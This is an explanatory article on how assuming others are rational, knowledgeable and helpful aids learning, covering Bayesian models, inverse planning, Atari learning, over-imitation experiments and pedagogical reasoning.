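# Assuming that other people are rational and helpful, and how this makes learning from them easier

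## What a learner assumes about the people it learns from

Social learning is learning from other people by watching them, listening to them or being taught by them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts it with individual learning, such as a child exploring a room alone. Many animals learn from one another, but humans also use language and deliberate teaching. Psychologists, economists and AI researchers have all tried to explain why human social learning works as well as it does, and one explanation concerns what the learner assumes about other people. Someone watching a neighbour work will learn more if he assumes she knows what she is doing, or is trying to show him something, than if he assumes she is acting at random.

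Even the best scientist could not rediscover human knowledge by experiment in one lifetime, yet children pick up a good part of it in a few years. Shafto, Goodman and Frank (2012) start from this puzzle in *Learning from others*. They argue that children mostly learn by reasoning about people who already know things, rather than by rediscovering those things themselves.

One criticism of earlier theories is that most formal models of learning take data as given, without considering how it was produced. Much of what a child sees happens because someone acted for a reason. A source is anyone whose actions or words a learner uses as evidence. A potter who just wants to make a pot is only a source to a child who watches. An informant is a source who communicates on purpose, honestly or not. A teacher is an informant who knows the answer and wants the learner to reach it, such as a parent who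 ties a shoelace in front of a toddler to show how it is done.

### Three cups of coffee

Shafto and colleagues introduce the idea with a story about a Paris resident looking for the best coffee in the city. Far from home, she sees three people each buy a coffee at a different café. A man in a baseball cap and an "I heart Paris" T-shirt looks down at his cup. Véronique, a neighbour of hers, also looks down at her cup. Madeleine, another neighbour, notices the resident and nods at the cup.

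The tourist probably walked into the first café he came to, so his cup is hardly evidence that the coffee is good. Véronique is a local and may have crossed the city for this particular coffee, though she may also have been in a hurry. Madeleine has all but said that the coffee is worth the trip. The paper ranks Madeleine's café first, Véronique's second and the tourist's last, but notes that Madeleine could have terrible taste. The three scenes look almost the same apart from the nod, so the ranking comes from what the onlooker assumes about the causes of each.

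### Bayes' rule, and the term in dispute

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for changing one's mind in the light of evidence. Let h be a hypothesis, one of the possible states of the world among which the learner must choose, and let d be the data. Then

P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / Σ P(d | h′) P(h′),

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses. P(h) is the prior, the learner's degree of belief before seeing anything. P(d | h) is the likelihood, the probability of the data if h is true. The result, P(h | d), is the posterior.

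Suppose one in five Paris cafés serves good coffee. The prior probability that a café is good is then 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4. If an observation is three times as likely at a good café as at an ordinary one, the odds become 3 to 4 and the posterior is 3/7, about 0.43. If the observation is equally likely at both, the posterior stays at 0.2, however striking the observation was.

When the data come from a person, Shafto and colleagues split them into an action a and its effect e, and let the learner take account of the person's goal g. The formula becomes

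P(h | a, e, g) ∝ P(e | a, h) P(a | g, h) P(h).

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to". The learner calculates the right-hand side for each hypothesis and divides each result by the total. This product relies on two simplifying assumptions, that the effect depends on the action and the state of the world regardless of the motive, and that the goal alone is no evidence about the hypothesis (Véronique's wanting good coffee doesn't improve the coffee).

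The last factor is again the prior, which here is how common good coffee is in Paris. The first factor describes how the world responds to the action. Anyone who pays for a coffee gets a cup of something, whether the café is good or bad, so in this example the factor equals 1 under both hypotheses and doesn't affect the comparison. The middle factor, the action likelihood, is the probability that a source with goal g would do this if h were true. The tourist is equally likely to walk into a good café or a bad one, but Véronique, if she came for the coffee, is more likely to walk into a good one.

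Shafto and colleagues call this middle term "fundamentally psychological". They can accept the conventional account of priors and physical causes, and disagree with other theorists only about this term. Conventional models either leave actions out or treat them as uniformly random, in which case P(a | g, h) is the same for every hypothesis and cancels. Either way, the model makes no distinction between the three coffee drinkers, and the learner ends up at a probability of 0.2 in all three scenes.

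### Softmax choice

To put a number in the middle, the learner needs a theory of how people choose. Perfect rationality is too brittle for this, because a single odd choice would then have probability zero and the learner could make no sense of it. Goodman, Baker and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Cause and Intent*, used a softer rule, which modellers call softmax choice:

P(a | g, h) = exp(β U(a)) / Σ exp(β U(a′)).

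U(a) is the benefit the source can expect from action a, minus the action's cost, given the goal g and a world in which h is true. The sum runs over all the actions open to the source. The parameter β sets how closely the source's choices follow U. Franke and Degen explain in *The softmax function* that β = 0 makes every action equally probable, and that as β grows towards infinity the source always takes the best one. Negative values favour the worst. The odds of one action over another are exp(β × the difference in U), so only differences in U matter. With a difference of one unit and β = 5, the better action is about 150 times as probable. Doubling every U has the same effect as doubling β, so one can't interpret a value of β without knowing the scale of U.

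Suppose a good cup of coffee is worth 3 to Véronique and an ordinary cup 1, the trip across town subtracts 1, and the café on her own street is ordinary. If the distant café is good, the trip yields 3 − 1 = 2, one more than staying on her street. If it is ordinary, the trip yields 0, one less. The learner starts with a prior of 0.2 that the distant café is good, then sees her there.

| β | P(she goes, if the café is good) | P(she goes, if it is ordinary) | Posterior that it is good |
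|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.08 |

When β = 0, she is the tourist, and the learner learns nothing from her. The more rational she is, the more the learner learns from seeing her once. The last row shows, a little surprisingly, that a source who reliably leans towards the worse option is also informative, as long as the learner knows about the lean.

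Franke and Degen show that softmax probabilities result when a source always picks what looks best but misjudges each option by a random amount, provided the errors follow a Gumbel distribution rather than a bell curve. They also show that, among all the choice patterns with a given average benefit, softmax requires the modeller to assume the least. These are good reasons for a modeller to choose softmax over other formulas that rise with U, but neither is evidence that people choose this way. The 2012 paper uses a closely related rule, in which the probability of an action is proportional to its chance of achieving the goal. This is softmax with β = 1 and U equal to the logarithm of that chance.

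### Knowledgeable, rational, helpful

The table contains an assumption that is easy to miss. It lets Véronique's choice depend on whether the café *is* good, when a person can only act on what she *believes*. Written out in full, with b for her belief, the action likelihood is

P(a | g, h) = Σ P(a | g, b) P(b | h),

with the sum over everything she might believe. To replace b by h is to make what Goodman and colleagues call the knowledgeable-agent assumption: the source's beliefs about the matter at hand are true. They keep it apart from the assumption of rationality and grant that it does not always hold. Their defence is that people, and children above all, often watch an expert handle something that is new only to the onlooker.

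Ignorance and irrationality can look the same to an observer. Shafto, Eaves and colleagues (2012), in *Epistemic trust*, a study of how children decide whom to believe, model an ignorant informant as one who picks at random from the possible beliefs. Under this assumption, if Véronique is very rational (β = 3) but there is only an even chance that she knows the distant café, the learner's posterior falls from 0.83 to 0.40. The posterior is also 0.40 if she is much less rational (β = 1) but certainly knows the café, so the learner can't distinguish the two cases from one sighting of her.

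Helpfulness differs from the other two properties because it concerns the person's goal. Véronique wants coffee and may not care who is watching. Her action is goal-directed, meaning that she chose it to bring about a result in the world. Madeleine nods to change what somebody else believes, and if she is helpful, she wants that belief to be true. Any of the three properties can be missing while the other two are present. A friend who recommends a café without knowing that it changed hands last month is rational and helpful but wrong. A brilliant mathematician may want her students to understand and still choose bad examples. A card player may know his own hand and play it well without wanting to inform anyone.

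### Two ways to be malicious

An informant with bad intentions can deceive a learner by lying or by choosing true but misleading evidence. How much the learner can still learn depends on which of these the informant does.

Warner, Stoess and Shafto (2011), in *Reasoning in teaching and misleading situations*, built a game around the first method. A boat lies behind a row of three windows and fills one, two or all three of them. The informant sees everything and opens two windows, and the learner must say whether there is boat or water behind the third. If the boat fills all three, a teacher opens the two ends, since only the largest boat reaches both. A misleader opens one end and the middle, which shows the learner nothing false but leaves open whether the boat extends to the third window. In the paper's model, the probability that the informant shows data d is proportional to the learner's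 belief in the truth after seeing d, raised to a power. This is softmax choice again, with the power as β. If the learner draws no conclusions from the informant's motives, an informant with β = 1 opens the two ends of the largest boat half the time, and one with β = −1 does so a fifth of the time. Real players were much more consistent. For the largest boat, students told to help opened both ends 98 per cent of the time, and students told to trick their partner kept an end hidden 99 per cent of the time.

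Someone who misleads without lying also adapts to how suspicious he thinks the learner is. Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2023), in *Inferring the truth from deception*, used a game in which the learner guesses the outline of a hidden rectangle from points marked as inside or outside it, and the informant cannot lie. The informant's best plan is to pick points that suggest the wrong rectangle if he expects the learner to trust him, and points that reveal as little as possible if he expects suspicion. Ransom, Voorspoels and colleagues (2017), in *A cognitive analysis of deception without lying*, also treat misleading and being uninformative as separate tactics, and distinguish both from lying.

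In *Epistemic trust*, the unhelpful informant tends to give an object any name except the one he believes is right. He is a liar by the dictionary definition quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, "to make a false statement with the intention to deceive". The entry finds numerous problems with that definition, and philosophers have not settled on one, but it is close enough for this purpose.

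When the evidence is true, a cautious learner can ignore the informant's motives and rule out only the hypotheses that the evidence contradicts. In the boat game, this leaves the learner unsure between two boats, but it never rules out the right one. The same procedure fails when the informant lies, because taking the statement at face value rules out the truth. Knowing that the informant is lying does not always solve this problem. If an object has two possible names, the learner can infer the right one from a consistent liar's answer, but if it has four, the answer rules out only one and leaves three.

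### The claim of 2012

Shafto and colleagues conclude that learning "will likely be very difficult" for someone who sees other people's actions as random, or even malicious. The problem becomes "much more tractable" for someone who sees others as approximately rational, goal-directed agents, or as knowledgeable and helpful teachers, because the learner can then find out what they already know. The description of rational, goal-directed agents does not mention knowledge, but the paper's calculations depend on them having it. Shafto and colleagues say they assume knowledgeable sources to keep the exposition simple, and that a learner could instead infer who knows and who means well.

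The idea soon appeared in proposals for AI. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) described an intuitive understanding of other minds as part of the "start-up software" that lets children learn quickly, and recommended building it into learning machines. Their example is a child watching someone play an unfamiliar video game. By assuming that the character on the screen is seeking rewards and avoiding harm, the child can work out which objects are good and which are bad without playing.

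The claim leaves "more tractable" ambiguous. It could mean that one observation shifts belief further, as in the table above, that the learner needs fewer examples, or that it needs less computation, and improving one of these could worsen another. The paper's calculations cover toy problems, such as a box with two buttons, with a few equally likely hypotheses and causes that never fail. The phrase "random or even malicious" also groups two conditions that learning theorists treat separately. For example, E. Mark Gold's 1967 proof that rich classes of languages are unlearnable assumes that an adversary can choose the learner's data, and the problem is easier when the data are drawn at random.

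Whether people actually reason like this is an empirical question, and there are rival accounts. In some of those described in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, learners follow evolved rules that respond to simple cues, such as the age or size of the person they learn from. In others, ordinary reinforcement leads learners to attend to whoever gets good results. Neither kind of account requires learners to reason about goals or beliefs.

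The learner must also know or guess the goal, g. Shafto and colleagues say that even a guess is often enough, but they have no complete list of the goals people might have, and Véronique would do exactly the same thing whether she was in a hurry or looking for good coffee. The learner's view of other people can also be wrong. A learner who mistakes the tourist for a local will move from 0.2 to 0.83 just as quickly, with no evidence to justify the change.

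## Learning from what a knowledgeable person does

An onlooker can learn how a machine works by watching someone who only wants to use it. If the user knows how the machine works, his actions depend on that knowledge, so the onlooker can infer the mechanism from what he does. Shafto and colleagues illustrate this with a box that has two buttons and a light. Bob presses both buttons at once, and the light comes on.

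### The two-button box

The learner considers four hypotheses: button A alone controls the light, button B alone controls it, the light needs both buttons, or neither button does anything. Each has a prior probability of 1/4. Causes never fail in this example, so pressing both buttons always turns on the light under the first three hypotheses and never does under the last. Bob can do nothing, press A, press B or press both.

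If Bob acts at random, he presses both buttons with probability 1/4, regardless of how the box works. If he knows how it works and wants the light on, the probability depends on how many of his options would turn it on. When both buttons are required, pressing both is the only option that works, so he does it with probability 1. When A alone or B alone controls the light, he could press that button or both, and in the model he does each with probability 1/2.

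Each product in the table is the probability of the light times the action likelihood times the prior, in that order. The posterior is the product divided by its column's total, which is 3/16 if Bob acts at random and 1/2 if he is knowledgeable.

| Hypothesis | Bob acts at random | Posterior | Bob knows the box and wants the light | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 | 1/3 | 1 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 | 1/4 |
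| B alone | 1 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 | 1/3 | 1 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Both needed | 1 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 | 1/3 | 1 × 1 × 1/4 = 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The light rules out the last hypothesis no matter who pressed the buttons. The rise from 1/3 to 1/2 comes entirely from the assumption about Bob. If one button were enough, he could have turned on the light in two ways, so he would have been less likely to press both buttons.

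The exact figure depends on which hypotheses the learner considers. If she adds a fifth, that either button works alone, Bob has three ways to succeed under it. The probability of "both needed" is then 3/7, or about 0.43, compared with 1/4 if he acts at random. She can also infer only what matters to Bob's goal. If the box had a hidden buzzer, his pressing would give her no information about it, because he only wanted the light. Bob isn't trying to teach or deceive anyone here, and either aim would change the action likelihood.

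### Effort, and a goal the learner has to guess

The box comes from the 2009 work of Goodman and colleagues, whose own model is richer in two ways. The actor weighs rewards against effort by softmax choice, as Véronique did with her trip across town. The learner also doesn't know the goal at the start, and has to work out the goal and the mechanism together:

P(h, g | a, e) ∝ P(e | a, h) P(a | g, h) P(h) P(g).

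The new factor, P(g), is the learner's prior over goals. A learner who cares only about the box adds up the results for all the goals. In the simulations, a desired outcome is worth 6, each action subtracts 1, and a cause produces its effect 85 per cent of the time.

The inference is stronger if pressing buttons has a cost. Suppose the reward is 6, each press costs 1, β = 1 and, for simplicity, causes never fail. If the light needs both buttons, pressing both is worth 6 − 2 = 4 and no other choice is worth more than 0, so Bob presses both with probability 0.97. If A alone is enough, pressing A is worth 5 and pressing both is worth 4, so the probability that he presses both is only 0.27. With the four original hypotheses, the probability that both buttons are needed is now 0.64 instead of 0.5. If β = 2, it is 0.81, since a more rational Bob is less likely to press an unnecessary button.

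In this case, the learner can infer almost as much without knowing Bob's goal. Suppose the learner thinks Bob is equally likely to have wanted the light or nothing. Someone who wanted nothing would press both buttons only about 7 per cent of the time, because pressing takes effort. Seeing Bob press both therefore raises the probability that he wanted the light from 0.5 to 0.87. The probability that both buttons are needed is then 0.61, compared with 0.64 when the learner knows his goal. The learner would have more trouble if Bob enjoyed pressing buttons for its own sake, because he would press both however the box worked.

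### Bets on dying flowers

To test whether people reason this way, Goodman and colleagues gave short written stories to fifteen members of the MIT community. The stories covered nine scenarios, three each about mechanical, biological and chemical systems, and each scenario had three versions. In the Social condition of one scenario, you work at a plant nursery, and a coworker is tending nearly dead flowers of a kind you haven't seen before. He pours a yellow liquid and a blue liquid on them at the same time, and by the end of the day they are growing again. In the Self condition, the coworker is away, and you find the two liquids among his supplies and pour both on the flowers at once. In the Prior condition, the coworker drinks the yellow liquid while pouring the blue one on the flowers, so one of the two actions is an unlikely cause.

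Each participant read one scenario per condition in each of the three domains and divided $100 in bets among five explanations: the first action alone, the second alone, either one, both together, or neither. In the Social condition, people bet significantly more on "both together" than on any other explanation. The physical evidence can't explain this, because it fits "either one" at least as well. People bet less on "both together" in the Self and Prior conditions than in the Social condition, and in the Self condition its lead over "either one" was not statistically significant.

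Participants then rated how plausible each action was as a cause. Across the Social and Prior stories, the less plausible they found the second action, the less they bet on "both together", and the ratings accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in bets. The same relation held within each condition. Bayes' rule predicts this kind of gradual trade-off, whereas a mechanism that switched social reasoning on or off would produce a jump.

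The study is small, and it tests only the general pattern, since the model's numbers depend on parameters that nobody measured. The Self condition also changes both who acts and what that person knows. Answers in that condition still leaned somewhat towards "both together", which the researchers suspect came from participants who imagined themselves as experts. Still, the results go in the direction the knowledgeable-agent assumption predicts, and Goodman and colleagues point to a 2008 study by Kushnir, Wellman and Gelman in which children, too, treated a knowledgeable person's deliberate actions as better evidence about causes than an ignorant person's.

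### Inverse planning

Inverse planning infers what someone believes and wants from what he does, using a model of how people plan their actions based on their beliefs and desires. The name comes from *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2009). Engineers also reason backwards from an agent's behaviour to estimate its reward function, a numerical description of what the agent wants.

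Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, used animated scenes about food trucks to test how people infer what someone wants and believes from his actions. In one scene, a hungry student leaves his office. Three trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, sometimes come to the campus, which has only two parking spots. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and turns back to the Korean one. People who watched this judged that he wanted Mexican food most and had probably expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, even though that truck never appears in the scene.

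The model produces the same conclusion by representing separately what the student sees, believes and does. It assumes that he notices everything in his line of sight, updates his beliefs by Bayes' rule, and chooses each step by softmax, with a small penalty per step. An observer considers many combinations of initial belief and desire and gives more weight to those that make the student's actual path likely. This relaxes the knowledgeable-agent assumption, because the student can be wrong about the far spot, as he is here, as long as his beliefs are reasonable given what he has seen.

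In the first experiment, 16 people rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 scenes. The model's predictions correlated with their average ratings at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The researchers also tested versions of the model with parts removed. The correlations fell to 0.72 for desires and about zero for beliefs when the model assumed that the student always knows where the trucks are, and to 0.75 and 0.10 when it assumed that walking takes no effort. The strongest alternative model ignored mental states and converted the direction of movement straight into ratings. It did about as well as the full model on beliefs, at 0.77, but reached only 0.62 on desires.

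The researchers excluded from these correlations five scenes in which no rational agent would have moved as the student did, so the results provide little evidence about how people interpret behaviour that makes no sense. The model's good fit to people's ratings of desires also comes almost entirely from differences between seven broad types of scene. Within a type, its predictions were not significantly related to the ratings.

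The second experiment is closer to learning from a knowledgeable person, because the participants had to work out facts about the world that only the agent could see. Three food carts, Afghani, Burmese and Colombian, stand in the north, west and east spots in an unknown order. The agent prefers Afghani to Burmese and Burmese to Colombian, and keeps looking until he finds the best cart that is open. The Afghani and Burmese carts may be closed, but the Colombian cart is always open. On one path he sees the north spot, walks on until he can see the west spot, then returns north to eat.

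He walked away from the north cart, so he was hoping for something better. He came back without checking the east, so he must already have known that nothing better was there. The only arrangement that fits is Burmese in the north, Afghani in the west but closed, and Colombian in the east. Participants overwhelmingly chose it too. Across 19 paths, the average judgements of 176 people correlated with the model's at 0.91. Their correlation with the movement-only rule was 0.61, even though the researchers fitted 48 separate weights for that rule.

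### One action, many explanations

The puzzle with the carts has a single answer because the researchers told participants what the agent liked. An ordinary observer usually has to guess both what someone believes and what he wants, and many combinations can explain the same action. If the student walks straight to the Korean truck, he may like Korean food best. Or he may prefer Mexican food but think the far spot is empty, or prefer it only slightly and not want to walk that far. P(a | g, b) is high for all of these combinations, so only the observer's priors can favor one over another.

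A detour is informative because it takes extra effort, so someone needs a reason to make one. Baker and colleagues found that people's inferences, like the model's, were stronger when the student went to look behind the building than when he took the nearest truck. But more behaviour isn't always more informative. On the longest path in the second experiment, the agent looks north, west and east, then returns to the west. People were less sure about the carts after seeing this path than after the shorter one above, because different combinations of closed carts could explain the changes of direction.

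Someone who wants to learn about the world from an action therefore has to determine the actor's desires or beliefs some other way. The knowledgeable-agent assumption does this for beliefs by taking them to be true. But if Bob wrongly thinks that his box needs both buttons, he will press both, just as an expert would if the box did need them, and the learner will adopt his false belief as well as his habit.

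This reasoning also takes a lot of computation. For the carts, the model had to compute a plan for each of 24 possible worlds and each belief the agent might start with. Baker and colleagues note that optimal planning of this kind is intractable in general, although good approximations exist for many problems. So assuming that people are rational can reduce the number of observations a learner needs while increasing the computation each one requires.

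Baker and colleagues suggest that observers may also assume people are rational in settings where they are not. People probably plan well when they walk to get food, but experiments have found them violating the theory of rational choice in many other settings.

### Frostbite

In Frostbite, an Atari game from 1983, the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes while avoiding birds and other hazards. Lake and colleagues point out that someone who watches an expert avoid the birds can infer that the birds are dangerous without seeing one hit the player. Dodging a bird takes time and effort, and an expert would have little reason to do it if birds were harmless.

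DQN, a 2015 program, learned Atari games by trial and error. After 924 hours of Frostbite, it scored less than a tenth of what a professional games tester managed after about two hours of practice. Two researchers who were comparing DQN with people tried the game themselves. They watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube, and after at most 20 minutes of playing, their scores were comparable to the tester's or better. The trial was informal, and both players knew what they hoped to find.

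In *Human Learning in Atari*, Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017) compared groups of people who had never played the game. The 71 who started without help averaged 356 points in their first game. The 72 who first watched an 86-second video of a fairly good player averaged 1,144, and the 72 who read the instruction manual averaged 1,848. Blurring the birds and fish into unrecognizable blobs made no significant difference, so ordinary knowledge about birds seems to be of little use. A real bird might be food or might attack, but it couldn't push a person around as the birds in the game do.

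The video helped, but the experiment doesn't show that viewers reasoned about the player's goals. The video also showed what happens when someone lands on an ice floe, which is evidence about how the game works whatever the player intended. Tsividis and colleagues argue that viewers did more than copy a winning routine, because the manual also helped and it contained no routine to copy. Their argument is suggestive, but readers and viewers may have learned in different ways. A better test would compare the video with one in which an aimless player happened to cause the same events.

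In *Avoiding frostbite: It helps to learn from others*, a commentary on the paper by Lake and colleagues, Tessler, Goodman and Frank (2017) argue that a machine that learns like a person must be able to learn from other people. Watching others speeds up learning, and language gives access to abstract things that nobody can observe. Knowledge can also build up over generations until it exceeds what anyone could discover in a lifetime. Tessler and Goodman later worked with Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025) on a model of this kind, described in *Language and Experience*, that infers how a task works from both its own experience and other people's words.

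Machines have since overtaken people at these games, at first without any such help. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that DeepMind's Agent57 outscored humans at all 57 games in the standard Atari set in 2020. For the skiing game, it needed 80 billion frames of practice, which would take a person nearly 85 years. A later program that could consult the game's manual learned the game several thousand times faster. Social information was therefore not needed for a high score, but it greatly reduced the practice required.

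### Why children copy useless steps

If people learn how things work by watching purposeful actions, a demonstrator who includes a pointless step should sometimes mislead them. In 2005 Horner and Whiten showed chimpanzees and three- and four-year-old children how to get a prize out of a transparent puzzle box. The demonstration included a step that visibly did nothing, such as touching a rod to the top of the box. The chimpanzees left this step out, but the children copied it. Psychologists call this copying over-imitation. In *The Rationality of (Over)imitation* (2018), Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy note that children under two often skip such steps and that the copying appears later.

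Goodman and colleagues explain over-imitation as the two-button inference made by someone with weak priors. With the earlier figures and β = 1, a knowledgeable person who wants the prize performs both steps with probability 0.97 if both are necessary and 0.27 if one is enough. A child who begins undecided ends up 78 per cent sure that the extra step is necessary. An adult who begins only 5 per cent sure ends up 16 per cent sure. On this account, the chimpanzees reason well enough about the box but don't use the demonstrator's reasons, so nothing leads them to believe that the rod is necessary. Shafto and colleagues therefore regard over-imitation as a sensible policy for anyone surrounded by people who know more.

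Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, agree that children come to believe the useless step matters, but think this happens automatically. They argue that a child who sees an adult deliberately act on an object encodes the action as part of how the object works. Their best evidence is that children often kept copying the step under time pressure and even after direct warnings. A Bayesian learner ought to give a demonstrator's odd steps less weight after such a warning, so this result favours the automatic account, unless the children didn't understand or believe what the experimenters told them. Goodman and colleagues answer with the graded bets from their own study, but those bets were made by adults reading stories.

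Some evidence fits either version. *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* discusses earlier work in which children copied a useless step less when the demonstrator used a different tool for it than for the useful step. We would expect this if the children were misjudging what the tool does.

Other findings count against both explanations. In *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, 62 per cent of children copied a useless step at least once, even though the experiment used familiar objects whose workings they should have understood. Copying increased with age, and *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans* notes that adults copy useless steps more faithfully than preschoolers do. If weak priors were the whole explanation, copying should fade as people learn more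 about objects. The copiers in the school-age experiment also rated the step as sillier than the other children did. This counts against the idea that they copied because an easy step is worth copying even for someone who doubts it. If the prize is worth six times the effort of the step, a one-in-six belief that the step is needed is enough to justify copying it, but then the children who copy should be the ones who think the step might be useful.

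Social accounts explain this more easily. *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation* describes one, in which children copy because they want to belong to a group and be like the person they are watching. Another holds that children think the useless step is a rule about how the thing is done. Keupp and colleagues report that children copy more when an adult introduces the demonstration as "how daxing is done" than when the adult just invites them to open the box. They also copy more in front of others who do the same, and less when the useless step would destroy something that belongs to someone else. When a puppet later skips the step, children often object, which would be odd if they only wanted the demonstrator to like them.

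A wish for company can't fully explain copying either. *Social Learning in the Real-World* found high rates of copying among children and adults who didn't know they were in an experiment and had no interaction with the person they copied. In *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, children copied kind and unkind people equally, and preferred the kind ones only after learning there was more than one way to do the task.

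Keupp and colleagues think that children interpret the goal of the action, which fits the formula for joint inference fairly well. A step that visibly does nothing to release the prize is evidence about the goal, g. The demonstrator may want to perform the task in a particular way, as a footballer wants to move the ball without using his hands. Keupp and colleagues cite experiments by Schachner and Carey (2013) in which adults who saw an inefficient movement concluded that the movement itself was the goal. A child who reasons this way can copy the tap on the box without believing that it releases the prize.

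A theorist can make almost any copying look rational by choosing the goal afterwards. Asking children what they think the step does, separately from whether they copy it, helps limit this problem. The ratings for familiar objects suggest that many children knew the step was useless and copied it anyway. But with a strange machine and a single tool, it remains plausible that children copied the step because they misunderstood what caused the result.

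## Learning from someone who is trying to teach

When Bob pressed both buttons because he wanted the light on, the learner ended up 50 per cent sure that the light needed both. She can be more confident if he was trying to teach her. A teacher chooses a demonstration for its effect on the learner's beliefs, so the learner can consider what else he might have shown her and why he didn't.

### Two equations that depend on each other

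Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, describe this kind of learning with one equation for the teacher and one for the learner. Let T(d | h) be the probability that a teacher who knows h is true shows the data d, and let L(h | d) be the learner's belief in h after seeing d. Then

T(d | h) ∝ L(h | d)^α

L(h | d) = T(d | h) P(h) / Σ T(d | h′) P(h′).

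The teacher considers only data that are consistent with the hypothesis h, and prefers the data that will make the learner believe h most strongly. This is the same rule as for informants in the boat game, with α in place of β. The learner uses Bayes' rule, with the probability of the teacher's choice given h as the action likelihood.

Each equation depends on the solution to the other. To solve them, one can start with a learner who thinks the examples are random and work out what a teacher would show her, then work out what a learner who expects that teacher would conclude, and repeat both steps until the numbers stop changing. Shafto and colleagues point out that people could arrive at the same result without going through these steps in their heads.

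The equations can have more than one solution. Suppose two examples are both true of two concepts. A teacher could use the first example for the first concept and the second for the second, and a learner who knew this convention would understand him, but the reverse convention would work just as well. The researchers get a single solution by starting from a random choice of examples. A real teacher and learner also need a common starting point, or both could reason correctly and still misunderstand each other.

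### Bob as a teacher

In 2012, Shafto and colleagues worked through this reasoning for the two-button box, with equal priors and α = 1. As before, if Bob presses both buttons, a learner who thinks he acts at random is left with three equally likely hypotheses. If he presses only A and the light comes on, she is certain that A alone is enough.

Now suppose A alone really is enough. Bob can press A, which would raise her belief in the truth to 1, or press both, which would raise it only to 1/3. He chooses in proportion to these numbers, so he presses both with probability (1/3) / (1 + 1/3) = 1/4. The same is true if B alone is enough. If the light needs both buttons, pressing both is the only way to turn it on, and he does it with probability 1. A learner who expects this gives "both needed" a probability of 1 / (1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. Bob can then take her new beliefs into account, and so on:

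| Round of reasoning | P(Bob presses both, if one button is enough) | Learner's belief in "both needed" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1/7 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 1/10 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 1/31 | 0.94 |
| Limit | 0 | 1 |

The first round takes her halfway from 1/3 to certainty. After that, it takes twelve more rounds to pass 0.95.

These figures also depend on what else Bob could have shown the learner. The calculation leaves out demonstrations that fail, such as pressing A alone when the light needs both buttons. If Bob can also choose those, or press nothing, her belief is 0.43 after one round and settles at about 0.46, slightly below the 0.5 she would reach if he had just wanted the light on. Pressing a single button to show that it doesn't work is now as good a lesson as pressing both, so a teacher with α = 1 divides his choices among these demonstrations. If he always picks one of the best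 demonstrations, her belief reaches 1 again. The learner therefore needs to know what the teacher's options were and how carefully he chose.

### What a teacher leaves out

A learner can also use a teacher's choices to infer things the teacher never demonstrates. Suppose a learner thinks a complicated toy is equally likely to have zero, one or two functions. Tim pulls a knob, the toy squeaks, and he stops. The learner now knows the toy has at least one function. If Tim acted at random, one function and two functions each have a probability of 1/2.

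If Tim is teaching and the toy has one function, he can show it or show nothing. The learner's belief in the truth would be 1/2 if he shows it and 1/3 if he doesn't, so he shows it with probability (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6. If the toy has two functions, showing none, one or both would make her belief in the truth 1/3, 1/2 or 1. He stops after one with probability (1/2) / (1/3 + 1/2 + 1), or about 0.27. Seeing him stop after one therefore raises the probability that there is only one function to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.27), or about 0.69. With further rounds, this probability approaches 1.

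If Tim simply loves squeaking, he would pull the knob and stop whether or not the toy could also light up, so the learner's probability that it can stays at 1/2. Someone's silence is evidence that there is nothing more to say only if they would otherwise have had a reason to speak, as a teacher would.

*The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy* (Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues, 2011) tested this prediction on 85 preschoolers at a science museum. The toy was a board with plastic pipes that could squeak, light up, play notes and show a reversed image of the child's face. The experimenter told 25 children that she would show them how her toy worked, and made it squeak twice. With 20 others, she did the same but then said that she had forgotten something and had to deal with it right away. With another 20, she pretended to have just found the toy and to make it squeak by accident. The remaining 20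 saw no demonstration. She then left each child to play and "figure out how this toy works".

| What the child saw | Playing time (seconds) | Kinds of action tried | Other functions found (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full lesson | 119 | 4.00 | 0.72 |
| Interrupted lesson | 180 | 5.30 | 1.30 |
| Accidental squeak | 133 | 5.90 | 1.20 |
| No demonstration | 206 | 6.15 | 1.15 |

On all three measures, the children who had a full lesson differed significantly from the other groups combined. They also spent 68 per cent of their time on the squeaker, compared with 53 per cent after the interrupted lesson and 38 per cent after the accident. The interrupted lesson is the most interesting comparison because those children saw the same friendly demonstration, and only the reason for stopping differed.

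In another experiment with 64 children, those the experimenter taught directly about the toy's squeak found 0.50 other functions on average. Children who overheard her teaching another child found 0.75, those who watched her squeak the toy for her own enjoyment found 1.00, and those who overheard her teaching their parent found 1.31. The researchers suggest that children expect a lesson for another child to suit them too, but don't assume this about a lesson for an adult, who knows different things. They can't rule out that children paid less attention when the pupil was a parent, although both groups that overheard a lesson learned about the squeak equally well. The statistical test also combined the children who were taught directly with those who overheard another child's lesson, and compared them with the other two groups, so it doesn't isolate the difference between learning from a teacher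 and watching someone enjoy the toy.

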